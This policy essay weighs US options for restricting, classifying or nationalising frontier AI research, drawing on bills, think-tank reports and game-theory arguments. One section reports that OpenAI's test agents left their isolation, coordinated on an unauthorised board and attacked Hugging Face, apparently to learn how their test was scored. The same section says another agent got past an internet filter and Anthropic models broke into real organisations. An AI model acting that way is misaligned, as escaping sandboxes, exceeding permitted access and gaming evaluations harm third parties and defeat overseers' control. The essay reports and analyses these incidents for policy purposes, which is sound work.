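- In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Mint's account of the charges mentions no foreign government.
- American officials suspect that a business associate of Jensen Huang worked with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe that national security was compromised.
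- The NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber security agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models, as reported by Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation would not be a theft of weights.
- Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights, but he offers no proof.

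None of this has led to closure. Former officials told a House committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). President Trump seems less concerned, and when asked about Chinese espionage after suspected intrusions into CIA and FBI systems, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us" (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*). Another conviction for stealing documents probably would not change his policy, but it might change if there were proof that China had the weights of the best American model.

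Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is in some sense enough to make a government project necessary. But moving the work into a government project would not automatically secure it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could end up with Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its data centres, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. The army ran Los Alamos, yet Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working there.

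### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Officials who learn of a dangerous development too late can't judge it before it spreads, and they may wonder what else they have missed. This happened in July 2026. Intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

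OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyber skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The aim seems to have been mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

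Both companies then stopped some work voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI responded with a broader pause covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters later reported that it had also shelved a model planned for October.

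No government is known to have ordered any of these pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an inquiry into several developers. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. The White House chose a voluntary accord and a system for reporting incidents. In September Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required companies to install a "kill switch" for rogue systems, according to Mint.

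The voluntary pauses probably made an emergency order less likely, because the companies had already done much of what one would have demanded. The damage was also limited, and few members of the public noticed any disruption. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if a company refused to stop, or if its agents had shut down a hospital.

The incident also shows a limit of compulsory reporting, since OpenAI could not have told officials on 13 July what it discovered only on 20 July. An inspector inside the company, or automatic monitoring of its agents, might have helped more, so repeated incidents would strengthen the case for inspection.

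### When a developer refuses

A developer's refusal matters more as the armed forces come to depend on its model. The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand assured access and the right to override a developer's limits if frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or early warning.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic in 2026 because other companies sold capable models. If one model were far better than the rest, excluding it would hurt the armed forces more than its developer. Officials would then be more likely to use production law to force the developer to supply it, or to insist on a contract that gave them the final decision. A developer with a large technical lead would therefore take a greater risk in refusing the state, even though it could more easily refuse ordinary customers.

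### DeepSeek and the next breakthrough

A rival's breakthrough makes the technology look more valuable and the domestic lead less secure. Governments can respond by hiding their own methods or by trying to move faster. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was an early test. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

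Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, largely over concerns about users' data. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but agreed to let sales resume that summer. The government did not classify American training methods or stop developers from publishing.

DeepSeek matched a model that was already on sale, using methods it described publicly. Closing American laboratories would not have deprived it of those methods. Even if a Chinese model took a clear lead, closure would slow the United States when it was already behind. The US government would find chip controls and funding for domestic developers more attractive, and it might press rival companies to pool their researchers.

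Officials have more reason to restrict access if they think a rival succeeded by copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. The foreword compares Chinese open-weight models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012, a House committee called that equipment a threat, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked.

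Yet the report's main recommendations are to build an American alternative, find out where Chinese models are in use, share threat information, punish illicit extraction and agree lasting rules with allies. The committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price buyers want. Building one would therefore require some American developers to publish more.

### After a catastrophe

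A catastrophe could create an audience that wants the state to stop AI research. Proposed AI laws have so far tried to interfere with companies as little as possible. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough incident, voters would welcome interference for its own sake. He thinks the many legislators new to the debate would need a message the public could understand, probably "ban superintelligence".

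He describes a range of possible warnings. A mild one might resemble the Hugging Face attack but interrupt services that ordinary people use. At the other extreme, AI might disable critical infrastructure or cause a pandemic, or people might find they could not fully shut a system down.

After a disaster of that kind, a government would want a measure it could announce within days. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would be easy to explain, and inspectors could check the largest data centres. The ban would be much less useful if the attackers had used a model whose weights were already public, though the pressure to announce something might be just as great. The restrictions might not last. Aschenbrenner calls the American response to Covid "late, crude, blunt", and most states lifted their stay-at-home orders within months. The government would probably need a statute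 to make an emergency closure permanent.

### The bills already in Congress

The best-known bill that mentions nationalisation, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require only proposals for it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

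The bill's other provisions would have an immediate effect. They would let the government obtain a company's most valuable secrets without buying a share in it. A developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a covered model unless it complied. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The Cairo Review attributes the phrase about nationalisation to a later draft by US Senator Marsha Blackburn and takes it as a sign of contingency planning. The draft, titled *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, also includes a compulsory evaluation programme.

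A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a department to authorise other advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Until the new review process was running, the bill would halt work on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs had used about twice that by October, and the leading American developers have more computing power. This closure by statute would therefore probably affect practically every new frontier model.

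Support for such measures has grown. Sanders has called for treating AI development as a national emergency, which is a securitising move. Outside Congress, Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and a new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development. In a September poll reported by AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

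Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Trump opposes binding rules, and he told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. A general ban is therefore unlikely to pass without another shock.

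Democrats also disagree among themselves about which ideas should go into a final bill and whether federal rules should override state laws, according to AP. The leading proposals include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Local votes are a poor guide to what the public wants from Congress. About 33 of 45 ballot measures on data centres restricted them, according to Landes, but voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

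Congress could still pass narrower measures. Wiblin expects support in both parties for stronger chip controls and for a law requiring companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. That law would amount to a temporary closure for any company that failed to do so. Legislators could also attach provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto, or refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they reject. Committees can question company staff under oath, which would reveal some developments that officials would otherwise learn about too late.

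Bills that can't pass now may still matter after a disaster, because a Congress in a hurry is likely to start from an existing text. If it starts from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would face compulsory testing and government access to their weights. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop them from training new frontier models.

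## What restriction would achieve and cost

After a disaster, legislators would have little time to ask what a restriction on AI research is for. Supporters claim that restriction would keep model weights from hostile states, keep dangerous methods from small groups, let one authority slow development, and put the most important decisions under public control. These four claims are easy to confuse, but they call for different measures, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

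Bostrom examined the trade-offs of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017, when most leading laboratories still published their methods. He distinguished the *control problem* of making AI do what its designers intend from the *political problem* of getting whoever holds powerful AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem because a small group is less likely to monopolise a technology that others can copy. It makes the control problem harder because more developers stay close behind the leader, who then can't slow down for safety without risking being overtaken.

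Bostrom thought almost any openness would be good in the near term. He suggested that even someone who eventually wants secrecy could favour publishing early, because early results will have spread anyway by the time they matter. But a laboratory that keeps the right to stop publishing later has not really committed to sharing anything. Leading American developers have since kept many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so the main question now is whether the state should add to that secrecy.

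### Four claims for restriction

The strongest case for government involvement is preventing theft by other states. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. That help doesn't require secret research. The government could protect several companies' data centres, or set security standards and make the companies pay to meet them. RAND has studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons that would apply to AI. Secret research might also stop a rival from learning the methods and training its own model without stealing the weights. But methods are much harder to guard than weights, and other researchers would probably rediscover many of them within months.

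Keeping dangerous capabilities from small groups mainly means restricting open weights. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* explains why officials are unlikely to accept the industry's assurances about open models. The government let Fable 5 return because classifiers would block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Bostrom argues that if some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against, the chance that nobody uses it falls with every independent group that has it. Suppose each group has a 1% chance of using it in a given year. The chance that nobody uses it that year is about 90% with ten groups and 37% with a hundred.

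An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, whose open models trail the leading models by about four months. A short delay is still useful if defenders can repair their software in that time. The delay would help much less against a new pathogen, because developing, making and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. For dangers that would outlast the delay, the case for an American restriction therefore depends on China restricting its own models too.

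On slowing development, Bostrom imagines a finished system that needs another six months of work to make it safe. A developer with a four-month lead would have to choose between finishing that work and keeping its lead. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single national project could set one threshold for pausing, whereas competing companies have a reason to relax theirs. The version of Anthropic's safety policy she cites let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

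OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 despite competition, but a six-month pause would be much longer. A national authority could order a longer pause at home, though it would still have to worry about foreign rivals. If the government had created the authority to beat China, its leaders would also find it politically difficult to stop training.

Public control is the hardest of the claimed benefits to achieve, though the argument for it is simple, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Yet in June 2026 a commerce secretary cut off two Anthropic models by private letter, after a competitor's chief executive had contacted another cabinet member. The public had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's decision to release the models. State control gives the public control only if a legislature writes the rules, officials explain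 their decisions, and someone outside the executive can overturn those decisions.

### Who would bear the costs

Restriction would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Bostrom suggests that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. They can see at once that a model can't write working code, but a dangerous model may behave well for months. Outside researchers can correct a developer's optimism if they have access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, both outside groups, examined what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people concerned about safety would have been much less comfortable if an underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency had done the job. He also expects classification to reinforce itself, since agencies can argue that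 only they have the information needed to judge AI, and nobody without a clearance can contradict them.

Secrecy would also slow the exchange of safety findings between developers. Companies use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's. In the Manhattan Project, compartmentalisation delayed the use of a promising uranium enrichment method that the navy had already tested. A similar delay in AI could leave one company's model with a fault that another had learned to fix. Bostrom concludes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

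Foreign researchers would be among the first to leave or lose access. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and the remaining quarter elsewhere. These figures are old, cover authors at one leading conference rather than staff at frontier companies, and include some researchers who have since become American citizens.

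The loss of researchers would depend on the measure. Export rules on foreign nationals generally exempt permanent residents, whereas security clearances normally require citizenship, so classification would exclude more people than a licence requirement. The government could make exceptions for non-citizens, as it did for Fermi and other refugees in the 1940s, but it would have to make many more. Classification could also deter the many researchers who choose employers that let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation.

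Foreign customers care more about losing access to the product than about whether its methods are secret. Rasser argues that every unpredictable pause pushes developers, businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which are already cheaper and nearly as good. He gives no usage figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. His argument applies mainly to sudden limits on access. A customer in Canada would probably not notice if a training method became classified, but would certainly notice an 18-day shutdown.

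The largest potential harm is political, because a government that controls the best AI could use it to monitor everyone else's chips and research, and so keep its control. Leicht thinks such a lockdown could be stable, unlike the attempt to restrict cryptography. He nevertheless expects restriction to continue and thinks the security concerns partly justify it. He wants to divide the resulting power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators.

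### One project or several

The most extreme proposal would merge Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares this with leaving the work to several companies. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is probably harmful on balance.

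Merging Western AI developers into one project would probably reduce racing between them, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling their chips might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

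The effect of centralising on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would also have more employees whom spies could bribe. Forethought therefore thinks centralising is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would try harder to steal them.

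Forethought is most confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to keep customers, which gives the rest of society access to the technology. A single project could keep its best models for itself, and a few insiders might secretly train them to obey one person. The project's founders could write rules against this, but Forethought doubts that rules would restrain an organisation that had become much more powerful than anyone enforcing them.

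Forethought lists several ways in which its conclusion could be wrong. Most of the dispute comes down to four questions.

| Question | Answer that favours one project | Answer that favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Would it reduce racing? | China can't speed up much in response, and regulation can't restrain American companies | China centralises too, and regulation works |
| Would it improve security? | The government can secure one site but not several companies | The government can secure several companies or make them secure themselves |
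| Could anyone prevent abuse? | Checks would hold even against a very powerful project | The project could ignore them |
| Which danger is greatest? | Loss of control over AI, or its spread to small groups | Seizure of power by a few people |

The Forethought paper puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledges that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept all the paper's reasoning about coups and still prefer one project, if that project could stop in time.

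Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on centralising, but describes how to make a single American project safer. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but prolonging the pause would require more senior approval. At each major stage, staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would have to agree by a supermajority. Employees could dissent anonymously through a representative, and an internal team would audit how the project managed its risks.

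These rules would address Forethought's worries about safety more fully than its worries about abuse of power. An engineer could stop a training run that was being handled carelessly, but couldn't stop a president from misusing the finished model. The board could refuse permission, but its refusal would only work if the president respected its authority. The project would also have no competitor with a comparable model.

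### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object to a national race for superintelligence, whether one project or several companies run it. They start from the assumptions of the race's supporters, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

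A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Excellent security would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up by stealing the research, but the leader would gain little from restricting research if poor security let the rival steal it.

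A state that wins the AI race without a war is still in danger. According to Katzke and Futerman, AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But sudden improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of AI that can defeat foreign armies may also be able to overthrow their own government.

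Katzke and Futerman think states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, so racing could still be unavoidable. They illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. On the reading that fits their description, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

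Suppose restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 1/9. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival has only a 12% chance of doing the same, so inspections could be quite imperfect and still work.

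The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were above 10, racing would always be the better choice. A government that thinks it can avoid war, control the AI and remain democratic will set the value far higher than 2. The calculation helps show that the disagreement is about this value, but it can't determine what the value should be.

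Another example shows why a cautious state might race to build superintelligence. In it, the US government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the US doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision.

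Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about verifying such an agreement. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But private companies already use enormous data centres to train and run commercial models, so inspectors would have to learn what the computers were doing, which could expose trade or military secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient or widely distributed training would make verification harder still. Classification would also make it harder, because a state that hides its research can't easily prove that it has stopped.

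Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state that races may be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might start a race. They also report that James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, states have much less military reason to race, though a frightened government might still attack. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

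A joint project between governments would avoid some of these problems. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea, including a version based on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries once jointly owned communications satellites. The members would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. They would still have to decide how much power each of them had, and a rival outside the coalition might fear the project as much as it would fear a national one.

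### Public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both nationalisation and smaller government stakes. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will succeed, and that many firms therefore need to try. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would start choosing winners and companies would compete for their favour.

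Thierer's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, appointed by President Carter to help reform it, concluded that the board was protecting airlines from competition at passengers' expense and should be abolished. Thierer also points out that the Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. He worries most about speech, since a government with influence over AI companies could press them to change what their models tell people.

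The steel case is good evidence against government vetoes, but it offers little evidence about shares without special rights. Competition also does not deal with every danger. If a company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, the patients harmed may never have been its customers. Thierer would handle such problems with generally applicable rules and share the profits through broad taxes rather than ownership.

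Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take ownership of AI companies without compensating their owners. He considers AI a question of sovereignty. Some researchers at these companies say their work has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and outsiders can't tell whether they are right or helping to inflate a bubble. Ackerman thinks executives who are building technology that dangerous, or only pretending to, should not be in charge of it. He also expects AI to destroy many white-collar jobs for the benefit of a few owners.

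Ackerman is right that private companies are imposing risks on people who never agreed to them, but his remedy is weaker. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which no longer lets the president requisition property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. He also objects to AI companies becoming part of the security state, but a presidential takeover under a defence law would probably give the security agencies more control over AI. A publicly owned developer would need independent directors and a charter from Congress to be meaningfully accountable to the public.

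### A review with deadlines

Rasser's proposed agency would regulate finished models without owning the companies. Developers would submit to a 30-day review before release, and independent evaluators would check the results. If a credible and urgent threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish a written decision. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

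The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring. A model that gave moderate help to people misusing it could stay on sale, with fewer users and better record-keeping. Officials could impose temporary restrictions if users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Under this scheme, the government could have asked Anthropic to fix the flaw Amazon reported, without two models being shut down worldwide.

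Thierer would object that the companies might capture the agency. Rasser replies that companies already influence decisions through private contact with officials, as Amazon did in June. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, limit their movement to and from industry, and fund the agency through Congress rather than company fees. The Government Accountability Office would review it, and Congress would have to renew it periodically. These rules would make capture harder, though industry would still employ many of the people who understand the models best.

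Money may be a more immediate obstacle. Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has about 30 staff and received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would need $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises another proposal, under which CAISI must evaluate a model but can't block it, and the developer may release it if CAISI misses the deadline. An understaffed CAISI would have little effect under those rules. Rasser's agency would have stronger powers, but its emergency orders would also lapse if it worked too slowly.

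Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers letting CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release. That would make responsibility clear and help the decision-makers use classified information. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary issued the June order, so it would need more independence than it has now.

A review before release would also miss dangers that arise during training, testing or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. To catch them, a reviewer would need some access to work inside the company, which would bring the reviewer's role closer to supervising research.

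### Keeping only the dangerous details secret

Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness suggests a less drastic policy, in which governments could apply different rules to each kind. A developer can publish how it makes models safe without publishing the models, and can describe what a model can do without explaining how to build it.

| Information | A selective rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
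| Safety methods | Publish | Some also make models more capable |
| Capabilities and serious failures | Publish in outline | News of a breakthrough may speed up rivals |
| Working attack tools | Share with defenders first, publish after a repair | Some systems never get repaired |
| Instructions for making pathogens | Restrict to approved researchers | Others may already know parts of them |
| Weights of the most dangerous models | Keep secure | Outside testers still need access |

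Software companies already use a version of this rule. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. There is usually a deadline, so the maker can't hide the problem forever. Anthropic did something similar in November 2026 when it showed its attack on lattice-based encryption to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it.

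Forethought suggests two arrangements for larger projects. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind the best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Both arrangements would let the state slow the most dangerous work without gaining a monopoly on everything built from that work. Leicht would add protection for whistleblowers and an independent body that can demand evidence after an accident, as aviation crash investigators can.

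Selective secrecy is hardest for research that improves safety and capability at once. A better way to see what a model is doing internally could help its developer remove dangerous behaviour, but it could also make the model more capable in general. A description of a jailbreak helps other companies block it but also helps attackers use it. An agency could share such work with approved outsiders, but it should choose them before the first urgent case. When the American government asked the journals in December 2011 to leave out details of the bird flu experiments, it had not worked out who should receive them.
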